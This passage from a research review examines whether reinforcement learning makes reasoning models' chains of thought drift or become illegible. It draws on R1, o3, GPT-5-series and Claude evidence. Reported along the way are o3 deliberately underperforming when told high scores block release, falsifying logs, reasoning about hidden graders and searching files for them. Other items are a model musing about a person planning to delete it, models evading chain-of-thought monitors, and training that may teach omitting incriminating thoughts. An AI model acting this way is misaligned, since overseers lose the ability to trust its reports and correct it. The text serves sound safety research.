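The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot, found the examples unfamiliar, including "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern". R1 is so large that most people use it through a hosting company, and nostalgebraist had noticed that badly configured hosts make it lapse into "token soup", the blogger's term for text whose words look almost as if they were drawn at random from the vocabulary.

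nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran Jose's code with a different host. The test used 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, without the usual multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how hard the reasoning was to follow, with higher scores for less legible text.

| | Jose's host (Targon) | nostalgebraist's host (Novita) |
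|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Samples scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Samples scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon figures are nostalgebraist's calculations from Jose's saved data. They differ slightly from the paper's, which put 29.4 percent of samples at 7 or above, but the share is well above zero in both.

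The accuracy figures are evidence against the possibility that Novita's reasoning was more legible because it was running an altered model. With about 300 samples per host, the 3.9-point gap in correct answers is about one standard error and could easily be chance, but the 11.5-point gap in incorrect answers is about three standard errors and is hard to attribute to chance. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, Targon's answers were wrong 78 percent of the time and Novita's 48 percent. Both hosts seem to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. Nobody has established what went wrong at Targon.

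*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate attempt to repeat Jose's experiment that also failed to get garbled text from R1. The worst sample, which scored 5, was a long, hesitant but readable attempt at a chemistry problem. To check whether the judge had changed, the researcher had GPT-4o rescore Jose's original samples, and the scores were about the same.

Jose accepted the criticism, calling it "pretty convincing", and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said the right precaution would have been to test each host's accuracy before trusting its output, instead of relying on the hosts' model labels.

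### What is left of Jose's results

If the host was at fault, some of the paper's other patterns need re-examining. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, and a faulty host has more chances to fail in a longer text. Suppose a host has a one-in-10,000 chance at each token of starting to produce nonsense. It would corrupt about 18 percent of 2,000-token chains of thought and about 63 percent of 10,000-token ones. Illegibility would then rise with difficulty even if the model had not drifted.

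The finding about size is also in doubt. In Jose's data, smaller models trained on R1's outputs scored about 3.3, which made them look more legible than R1 at 4.30. With R1 at 2.28, R1 looks more legible than the smaller models.

The faulty-host explanation fits less well with Jose's report that final answers were coherent even when the reasoning was not, because nostalgebraist says token soup can affect both. Answers are much shorter than reasoning, so a random fault would usually not affect them, but this may not fully explain why they stayed coherent.

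Jose still defends the results suggesting that models make some use of illegible text. Jose also thinks, without much confidence, that the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host. The repeat attempt in *What counts as illegible reasoning?* supports this for QwQ, whose scores were at least as high as in Jose's results.

However, reasoning with a high score can still make sense. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and when the researcher had another model translate a random sample of these passages, nearly all of them made sense in context. GPT-4o still tended to give higher scores to reasoning with a lot of Chinese. It also gave higher scores when QwQ repeatedly expressed doubt, with phrases like "maybe I messed up", even though a person could follow this easily. Other judge models' scores differed substantially from GPT-4o's on the same samples with the same instructions. So QwQ's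 scores are repeatable, but they reflect an unknown mix of language switching, confusion and perhaps some real gibberish.

The truncation result has a similar problem. Cutting QwQ's reasoning where it becomes illegible also removes everything after that point, including any clear reasoning, so lower accuracy doesn't show that the illegible part was useful. In a different test, the researcher who made the repeat attempt gave QwQ a complete chain of thought and had it answer. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

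In another experiment, Jose drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness. Jose argues that illegible text could still help a model more than no text, even if it helps less than clear reasoning would. nostalgebraist agrees that the rerun didn't test this, but suspects that Targon's gibberish didn't help.

### Does shorthand mean a new language?

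Text can also become hard to read without becoming incoherent. Many people expect reasoning models to invent a compressed language, because developers often penalize long answers to save money. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, sorts possible explanations for strange reasoning text. 1a3orn's *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026) examines the compression idea using DeepSeek V3.2, a later model that DeepSeek trained with both a penalty on length and a reward for consistent language.

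The test questions asked for the order of several events named after animals. Early in its reasoning, V3.2 wrote nearly complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs and spaces, abbreviated the animals' names and occasionally slipped into Chinese. The abbreviations did not save tokens, which suggests that this was not an efficient new code. One abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens, and the same passage with the names written out came to 89. In V3.2's vocabulary, "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one token.

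Shorthand that saves characters but not tokens makes sense for someone writing by hand or typing, so 1a3orn concludes that V3.2 is imitating people's hurried notes. Some of its mistakes in Chinese also suggest this. In one passage it wrote the meaningless 也不知到 where it clearly meant 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily choose the wrong one. Since a language model doesn't type, V3.2 most likely learned the error from text that people typed.

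This is good evidence about where the abbreviations and the Chinese come from, but it doesn't show whether the model's language drifted. The token count covers only the animals' names, and dropping a verb saves a token, so the shorthand as a whole may still be shorter than full sentences. The change also happens within a single answer, while measuring drift would require comparing V3.2's notes with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The model may have written just as tersely before that training, or the training may have made this style far more common. In the second case, the model's text would have drifted even though every abbreviation came from people.

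The most direct reply is that drift doesn't have to be efficient. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a LessWrong post by Caleb Biddulph, argues that reinforcement learning often leaves behind patterns that went along with high rewards during training but do nothing for the model, as evolution leaves vestigial organs. The worked example earlier has a simple case, a phrase that spread because it happened to accompany a careful method. So the wasted tokens in V3.2's abbreviations are evidence against a deliberate code but not against drift. 1a3orn acknowledged in the discussion of their post that it hadn't argued against drift.

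A reader of Biddulph's post objected that a length penalty should remove useless text. It probably does remove long useless passages, but three tokens barely change the reward for a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, so a short useless phrase could survive for a long time.

### What weaker readers can use

Sullivan and Koller's legibility test comes from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which checked whether weaker models could use the reasoning of 12 open models, rather than asking a strong model to score it. The researchers collected 84,396 chains of thought, one from each model for each of 7,033 questions in math, science and law-school logic. They then gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, longer and longer portions of the correct chains and had them try to finish the problem. For a fair comparison, they used only problems that all 12 models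 had solved. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the portions.

Here are seven of the 12 models, with rank 1 going to the most useful or the shortest reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to small models | Rank for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
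| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The paper's abstract describes the highest-performing models as the least useful to weak models that read their reasoning. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, but the next most accurate group includes Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which ranked first and third for usefulness. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, which they call transfer utility. Using only the 12 overall ranks gives a correlation of about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. So better models have at most a weak tendency to be harder for small models to follow.

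R1's rank is further evidence that it normally writes legibly, since small models could hardly make good use of incoherent text. QwQ's rank is more surprising given its high illegibility scores. Apparently, models with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters could still learn a lot from reasoning that GPT-4o rated as hard to follow. The comparison is imperfect because every large model could solve these problems, and QwQ may write more clearly on easy ones.

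Length matters much more than accuracy in these rankings. Models that wrote more tended to rank higher for usefulness, with a correlation of about −0.8 between the ranks for shortness and usefulness across the 12 models. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716, so a small model reading the longer text sees many more of the steps. Length isn't the whole explanation, since the length-adjusted usefulness ranking is still fairly similar to the original, with a correlation of 0.73.

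### Density is not drift

Much of the variation in transfer utility therefore seems to come from density, the amount of reasoning per word. Density and drift can both make a chain of thought hard to follow, but they are different problems. An expert's three-line proof is so dense that a student may be unable to fill in the missing steps, but every word has its usual meaning. The GPT-2 model that wrote "data of data of data" had drifted far, though its text was hardly dense.

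A text can become denser with no change in content. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning tokens into predictable ones, which belong to stock phrases that organize the reasoning, and less predictable ones, which contain the details of the problem. It shortens the text by replacing recurring phrases with single "supertokens". The result would look strange to someone who didn't know the code, but a lookup table could turn it back into ordinary English. To write such a table for words that have drifted, someone would first have to work out what they now mean.

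This suggests a way to tell density from drift. If small models can follow a chain of thought once someone fills in the skipped steps, the problem was density, but if they still can't follow it until someone replaces certain words, the problem was drift. Transfer utility doesn't separate these cases, so GPT-OSS-120B's low rank and Magistral-Small's last place are not yet evidence that their language drifted. Mistral used no KL penalty, which could have let Magistral-Small's language drift, but the model also writes some of the shortest reasoning of the 12, so density may explain its rank instead.

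Density still matters for safety. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* found some evidence that transfer utility predicts how well weak models can check a chain of thought in math and logic, though less so when the reasoning depends on facts. Terse reasoning could be a problem even in ordinary English if developers want cheap models to monitor expensive ones.

### Did countermeasures keep these models readable?

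nostalgebraist has read chains of thought from many open model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and has found nothing as strange as the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. 1a3orn reports much the same after looking at hundreds of examples. These are informal impressions, but they come from people who looked hard for odd text.

People who expect drift by default reply that legible models may be legible because their developers trained them to be. For R1, DeepSeek used readable examples, a language reward, and a model that scored both the chain of thought and the answer for harmlessness. V3.2 had a language reward too. We therefore can't infer from these models' readable text what outcome rewards do on their own.

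nostalgebraist's answer is that this makes the theory impossible to test. If illegible reasoning counts as evidence for drift, and legible reasoning only shows that someone prevented it, no observation of a released model could count against the theory. That's a fair complaint about arguments from finished models whose training is secret. It doesn't apply to experiments that switch a countermeasure off. DeepSeek did this with its 7-billion-parameter model, and the languages began to mix. The result supports the view that outcome rewards permit drift, but the drift it measured was mixing between two human languages, and one extra reward was enough to stop it.

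Among the large models, R1-Zero came closest to being trained without countermeasures, though its training still included a weak KL penalty. Jose gave its reasoning an average illegibility score of 4.59, slightly worse than R1's. After what happened with R1, that score needs checking on a reliable host, but hosted services no longer offer R1-Zero, so a rerun would be harder and more expensive.

The systematic tests described here also used models that have since been surpassed. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote about GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of other leading open models, including MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens per task in the firm's tests, more than the other leading open models. Its language therefore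 had far more opportunity to drift than R1's did on a typical science question, but the token count doesn't show whether it drifted.

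## Did the reasoning of leading commercial models drift?

The reasoning of at least one leading commercial model, OpenAI's o3, did drift. While o3 was training on capability tasks, it began to use several ordinary words in new ways, and researchers measured the change by comparing versions of the model saved during training. The evidence about other commercial models is thinner, partly because companies often show users only a summary of the reasoning. People who have read a lot of models' reasoning disagree about whether o3 is typical.

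### What o3 wrote

The best-known excerpts come from a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues on training models against scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In one passage quoted by 1a3orn, o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", then repeated a few similar words more than ten times. In another, o3 cycled through "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the task in fairly clear English.

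Schoen and colleagues compared how often such words appear in o3's reasoning and in web text from around 2017. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common when o3 answered science questions and 6,943 times as common in tests of its alignment. If people use a word once in a million words, a model that uses it 8,344 times as often writes it about once every 120 words.

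These rates show that the published excerpts were not rare accidents. 1a3orn had guessed that the excerpts were the oddest one in a thousand, but withdrew the guess after seeing the rates. The rates also count against the idea that o3 used odd words to hide its thoughts from people checking its alignment, since "marinade" was slightly less common in the alignment tests than on the science questions.

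1a3orn lists five other possible causes:

- The words belong to a more efficient private language.
- They happened to accompany successful reasoning during training, so training reinforced them along with it.
- They are filler that pushes an unproductive line of thought further back in the text, which helps the model make a fresh start.
- The language wandered at random.
- Two learned habits interfere with each other, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

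Deleting the odd words and measuring accuracy would help distinguish these explanations. Accuracy should fall a lot if the words are an efficient language, somewhat if they help the model start afresh, and hardly at all if they are only leftovers.

Informal tests of o3 suggest that much of its odd wording is left over from training and serves no function. One user added words like "disclaim" and "marinade" to a request for a sudoku, and o3 ignored them. When the user replaced them with random words, o3 remarked on the word salad and its output changed. nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out what a string of its own odd words meant. o3 tried ciphers and letter counts, and while doing so it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times without connecting it to the string.

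Schoen objects that o3 may be able to use words in its reasoning that it can't interpret in a prompt, because the model handles reasoning and prompts as separate channels. Both think the long repetitions are probably useless. But Schoen is certain that some single uses of the odd words mean something, and the best evidence is a study of o3 during training.

### How o3's words changed during training

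Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined saved versions of o3 from part of its capability training. These versions came before any safety or alignment training, so later stages can't have caused the changes.

The study is mainly about "metagaming", which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one test, for example, the model has to give private answers to a survey and then supply a copy to a safety board. The model is metagaming if it reasons about whether a hidden program will compare the two versions, even if it doesn't decide whether it is in a test or its guess about the program is wrong.

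Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of alignment and in tests of difficult engineering. A narrower measure, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was in an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On the engineering tests this share stayed at zero, so o3 had not started to say it everywhere. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

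Incentives also mattered. In one test, the researchers told o3 that OpenAI would not release it if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about the evaluation increased a lot during training in this version, but not when they said that a score below the threshold would block release.

The evidence of semantic drift comes from o3's words for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted how often "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the scenario o3 was given. o3 rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to outside oversight or scoring. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find such terms, because a sentence about a scoreboard looks normal and is much harder to spot than a phrase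 like "disclaim disclaim illusions".

These counts leave some doubt about how far the meanings changed. Suppose a model mentions real scoreboards in one of every thousand chains of thought, and also calls a grading system a "scoreboard" in 5 percent of the chains that discuss grading. If 2 percent of all chains discuss grading, half of the uses of "scoreboard" refer to grading. If 40 percent of chains discuss grading, about 95 percent of the uses refer to it, even though the model chooses the word in the same way. Since o3 did reason more about grading as it trained, part of the shift could come from a change of subject. Comparing only passages on the same subject would separate this effect from a change in meaning.

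Readers also disagree about how new these meanings are. In one excerpt, o3 wrote about wanting "to appear plausible to watchers". A commenter on 1a3orn's typology thought this needed no special interpretation, since anyone writing down their thoughts might imagine a reader. 1a3orn considers such usage a slight extension of an ordinary word, well short of the private languages bored nine-year-olds can invent in five minutes. Schoen replies that this description doesn't fit the data, and that nobody was claiming o3 had invented a language from nothing.

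"Redwood" is a clearer case. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes worked out that it was being tested but wrongly credited the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that "Redwood" seemed to stand for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so someone who took the name literally would misunderstand the reasoning. They also found that it came up more often than "OpenAI" in the five tests they focused on.

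### Did o3 behave differently?

In the survey test, o3 took misaligned actions at a high rate throughout capability training, and the rate fluctuated with no significant net change. In many of the alignment tests, the rate rose or stayed similarly high. The researchers looked for signs that o3 had adopted a villainous character, as some models do after training on bad behavior, and found none. o3 rarely succeeded in cheating on its training tasks.

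As o3 reasoned more about reward, it also began searching its working files for a grader it assumed was there. Metagaming occurred alongside both aligned and misaligned actions, so we can't tell from metagaming alone how o3 will act.

Safety training then had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, late capability training → release | Misaligned actions, late capability training → release |
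|---|---|---|
| A coding task that can't be done | 62.1% → 58.3% | — |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that the apparent success in the last row might only mean that o3 learned to stop writing such thoughts down, rather than to stop having them. They were still working on a way to tell. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies, though these figures come from different models.

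### The loops came from safety training

Schoen later helped release a few full chains of thought from o3 as it was before safety training. They contained "Myself" and "Redwood" in odd places, but far fewer repeated strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" than the released model's chains of thought. Schoen concluded that safety training caused most of the looping in the released model. This conclusion surprised Schoen, who had gathered from OpenAI's papers and statements that safety training hardly affected legibility. OpenAI's safety training included supervised training directly on chains of thought.

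The odd vocabulary appeared before the loops. The excerpts in the metagaming study all come from before safety training, and in them o3 already wrote phrases like "vantage of conversation" and used "parted" to mean "part". Capability training therefore produced strange words and new usages, and safety training seems to have turned some of them into loops. It is unclear why, but the examples may have come from a model that already used these words, in which case imitating them would have made the words more common.

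People often cite o3's gibberish as an example of what rewards for correct answers do to language, but the worst of it apparently came from supervised training. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the illegible passages in frontier models arose during RLVR on novel tasks. That explanation fits o3's changed meanings better than its loops. The loops also show that supervised training on reasoning text, which usually limits drift, can make the text worse.

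### OpenAI's later models

GPT-5's reasoning still contained unusual language. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an excerpt from METR's evaluation in which "Ear illusions" and "But forging above" appear between ordinary remarks like "Ok" and "Now final code steps". A reader of 1a3orn's typology also noticed long runs of dots in METR's excerpts, nearly all in blocks of 16.

In November 2025, METR read 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, and again found non-standard language. In one, the model wrote that some solutions might be invalid because of "code illusions". Another includes the phrase "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", which is terse but easy to follow once the reader knows that Kyle is an executive who plans to delete the model. METR found limited evidence that the model used less odd language than GPT-5, but the sample was too small for confident conclusions.

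GPT-5.3-Codex, which followed in February 2026, was worse in one respect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the testing organization Apollo Research counted how much of the reasoning was in non-Latin scripts such as Chinese:

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012% | 8,300 |
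| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

That is a more than 30-fold increase over GPT-5. Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, and appeared more often when the model fell into repetitive loops. Like R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese, this resembles the way bilingual people mix languages. Sullivan and Koller say it is unclear whether such mixing counts as genuine drift. Still, someone who reads only English would find the text harder to check.

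By the time of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI was more worried about a different problem, the model's lower monitorability in tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes the company as defining monitorability by how much incriminating information about misbehavior the chain of thought contains. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it is weak evidence about whether Astra's language drifted in training.

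### Odd habits in the answers

Users can't see most of the reasoning of commercial models, but they can see the answers, where odd wording has also spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175 percent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

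The main clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 percent of the data sets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favor the outputs that did.

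OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company thinks the habit also spread because some rewarded outputs containing goblins were reused as examples for supervised training, and the next model learned from them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics.

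A faulty score that favored particular words caused the goblins, and the words kept their usual meaning. So the goblins aren't evidence that rewarding correct answers leads to semantic drift. But they do show that one small reward can change the vocabulary of a large, well-trained commercial model far beyond the setting where the reward applies, and that later models can inherit the change.

Anthropic's Claude models have their own style, which users call "Claudish". The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* features the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, who built a program that translates it into plain English. According to the university's article, the terms come from software engineering and other technical fields, but Claude's style stands out for how often it uses them, how it combines them, and how compressed the result is. Sullivan and Koller count Claudish as language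 drift and cite the program's translation of "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" as "Only owners can merge". The Claudish version in this example sounds compressed but is longer, because it makes the same point twice.

A LessWrong post, *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into...*, describes another tendency, writing about abstract relations as if they were agents. Claude Fable 5 wrote that "the disk will not lie to you", apparently meaning that the saved file was more reliable than the prompt. The blog slhck.info (2026) complains about phrases like "it does not survive contact with the source data", and about documents that refute claims nobody had explained to the reader. Its author felt that Claude's reasoning had almost spilled into the answer.

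If that is right, a style that developed in the reasoning could appear in text that people read every day. Claudish is good evidence that commercial models can write unlike people, but weak evidence about why, because none of these accounts compares Claude's prose with that of the same model before reinforcement learning. The style might instead come from a reward that graders applied to answers, as with the goblins, or from text by earlier Claude models.

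### Why Claude's clear reasoning is hard to interpret

By most accounts, Claude's reasoning is clear English. This isn't strong evidence that long training needn't cause drift, because Anthropic hasn't rewarded only correct answers. Its rewards have also applied to the reasoning itself, sometimes by accident.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the known cases. For Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error did so in less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

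A grader that sees a model's reasoning may give lower scores when the reasoning looks strange or alarming, even without instructions to judge it. This would tend to keep the reasoning in conventional language. It could also teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, which is why Redwood Research regards showing the reasoning to graders as a safety problem.

Such errors can be hard to find. Checking 100 random episodes would almost certainly reveal an error that affects 8 percent of episodes, but would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching one that affects 0.01 percent. A company could therefore sincerely but wrongly report that it never applied rewards to the reasoning.

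Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the accidents had the largest effect. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so rewards for good answers also shape the reasoning. He also suspects that the examples Anthropic uses to start off a new model's reasoning pass on habits from earlier models. As a result, he thinks, Claude writes down much less of its thinking than OpenAI's models do. If so, its reasoning may be easy to read partly because it contains less of the difficult thinking.

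Developers commonly penalize long reasoning, which should at least lead a model to write "linter complaining" instead of "the linter is complaining". Schoen sees hardly any of this clipping in Claude's reasoning and takes this as a sign that something else in training rewarded full, polite sentences.

nostalgebraist draws a different conclusion from the same history. Anthropic had said that it stopped directly rewarding the content of the reasoning with the Claude 4.5 models, though it still started them off with reasoning text from earlier models. If long reinforcement learning always ruined language unless a reward prevented it, those models should have become less legible, and they did not. nostalgebraist suggests that the clear examples at the start protected them. Since o3's safety training was also pressure on the reasoning and made it less legible, nostalgebraist thinks we shouldn't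 assume that Anthropic's accidents made Claude's reasoning clearer.

The two explanations are hard to separate for Claude. Its good starting point consisted of reasoning by earlier models, and Anthropic had trained some of those models with rewards on their reasoning. The effects of those rewards could therefore have carried over into Claude's starting point.

Outsiders may also be judging summaries of the reasoning, which would be legible even if the original were not. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3...*, another LessWrong post, notes that according to the system cards for Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5, users would see the full reasoning unless it was very long. Anthropic dropped that wording for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the post's author suspects that users now see summaries more often, or always.

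The same problem applies to Google's Gemini. In the discussion of 1a3orn's typology, one reader recalled that Gemini's reasoning was unusually normal when Google still showed it in full. Jose, who had studied illegible reasoning in 14 models but not in Gemini, was willing to bet that it was odd, but neither of them offered measurements.

### Is drift what happens by default?

Schoen thinks that rewarding correct answers will produce significant semantic drift unless the developer prevents it. This claim is narrower than the one critics often attack, since Schoen doesn't expect a completely new language or endless loops. Schoen also thinks there are probably countermeasures that take few resources and barely reduce performance, but worries that companies won't apply them carefully and that nobody knows whether they would make the reasoning less honest.

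Besides o3, Schoen cites R1-Zero and a remark in Meta's report on its Code World Model. Meta found that gibberish usually lowered the reward and became less common early in reinforcement learning, but could increase later if some gibberish attempts succeeded and training reinforced them. This happened especially on software engineering tasks. Code World Model has no connection with o3, so it provides independent evidence. nostalgebraist accepts that this evidence shows reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish, but not that it explains why some frontier models are more legible than others.

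nostalgebraist's own view is that legibility depends on messy details of the training set-up and on the model's starting point. Many other models seem closer to ordinary English than o3, including some that are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. That makes o3 look like the product of a "janky / under-constrained training process" rather than a preview of what capable reasoning has to look like. 1a3orn largely agrees, and adds that midtraining sets the style of reasoning in general. On this account, GPT-5 and its successors sound like o3 because OpenAI trained them partly on o3's text.

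If 1a3orn is right about that, the OpenAI models shouldn't count as separate evidence. Suppose a model is four times as likely to write oddly if drift is the default as it is if drift isn't. Four independent cases would multiply the odds that drift is the default by 4⁴, or 256. If the last three inherited the habit from the first, the factor would be only about 4. The goblins show that this kind of inheritance happens at OpenAI, though the company hasn't confirmed it for o3's odd words. Inheritance is a poor explanation for the jump in foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 hardly used them. Schoen says explaining each new oddity as another training defect works only in hindsight.

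nostalgebraist's complaint about Schoen's view, described earlier, is that no observation of a finished model could count against it. But the view does make a prediction. Let c be the chance that a model's reasoning turns out legible if drift is the default, which is roughly the chance that its developer effectively prevented drift. Let q be the chance if drift is not the default. Then n independent, legible model families change the odds in favor of the default view like this:

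$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{c}{q}\right)^{n}$$

nostalgebraist names nine families besides Claude whose reasoning looks much more normal than o3's: Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, StepFun, MiMo and Longcat. Take q as 0.9. If 80 percent of developers prevent drift, the nine families reduce the odds to about a third of what they were. If only half do, the odds fall to about one two-hundredth. The default view therefore commits its supporters to thinking that effective countermeasures are very common, and developers could confirm or refute that by disclosing how they train. (The nine are probably not fully independent, since developers learn from each other's models and methods, so the real effect would be smaller.)

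However, this calculation counts legible reasoning as reasoning that hasn't drifted, and the two sides looked for different things. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn read many chains of thought, looking for text as strange as o3's. Schoen is mainly concerned with words like "scoreboard", which look normal and took extensive manual review to find. A casual reader of Kimi's or Qwen's reasoning could easily miss that kind of drift, so the legibility of nine model families is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

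o3's extreme strangeness looks like an exception, and its loops came largely from a particular stage of safety training. Milder semantic drift may be common, but researchers have measured it closely in only one commercial model. Open models would allow a better test. Researchers could compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, find the words whose use changed most, and check what those words refer to in passages on the same subject. They could also repeat the training with a grader that sees the reasoning and with one that doesn't, to measure how much of the reasoning's legibility comes from the grader seeing it.

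## Does a change in wording show that training can reach improbable strategies?

o3's vocabulary shows that training can make rare words common. The argument from drift needs more than this. It has to show that the same process could bring out a way of solving problems that the pretrained model would practically never have used. Some simple arithmetic makes that look plausible.

Suppose a phrase contains ten odd words, and the pretrained model gives each one a probability of one in a thousand at its place in the text. The whole phrase then has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A computer that sampled a billion phrases a second would take, on average, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe to produce it. Now suppose training raises each word's probability to one half. The phrase's probability becomes (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

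No single update has to be large. If each update multiplies the odds of every unusual word by 1.01, about 700 updates raise those odds roughly a thousandfold, and R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. That increase is also modest compared with o3's use of "marinade", which was thousands of times as common in its reasoning as in web text. Small updates can compound into text that the pretrained model would, in practice, never have produced.

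A tiny probability for one exact text means little, because even an ordinary 100-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ if each token has a probability of one half. An odd phrase is evidence of a real change only if similar phrases, taken together, were also rare before training.

### What a strategy needs that a phrase does not

The odd phrase was easy to reach because training could make each of its words more common separately. A word that appears in one sample in a thousand turns up about 10,000 times in ten million samples. Some of those samples earn a reward, so training can reinforce the word long before the whole phrase appears.

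By contrast, a strategy that works only when it is complete may never appear during training. If its prior probability is 10⁻⁹, we should expect to see it 0.01 times in ten million attempts, which is nearly twice as many as R1-Zero made. In 99 runs out of 100, training would never have an example to reinforce. A 95 percent chance of seeing the strategy at least once would take about three billion attempts.

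Now suppose the strategy has three stages that each earn some reward, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in an attempt that completes the earlier ones. About 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of finding the first stage. Once training has made that stage common, finding the second takes about as many attempts, and then so does finding the third. The whole search takes roughly 10,000 attempts instead of billions, plus the training needed to make each stage reliable.

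Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for a simplified language model in which only the final layer learns. If the starting model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of trials needed for training grows roughly as 1/α. When the starting model does little better than guessing and the reward is for the final answer, that number can grow exponentially with the answer's length. Checking each token for the reward avoids this exponential growth. With ten options at each of nine steps, a final-answer reward would require about a billion trials and a per-token reward about ninety, ignoring constant factors.

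The algorithms developers commonly use can't learn from near misses either, if the reward is only pass or fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gives them all a score of zero, because every reward equals the group's average. The problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, however close some of the attempts came.

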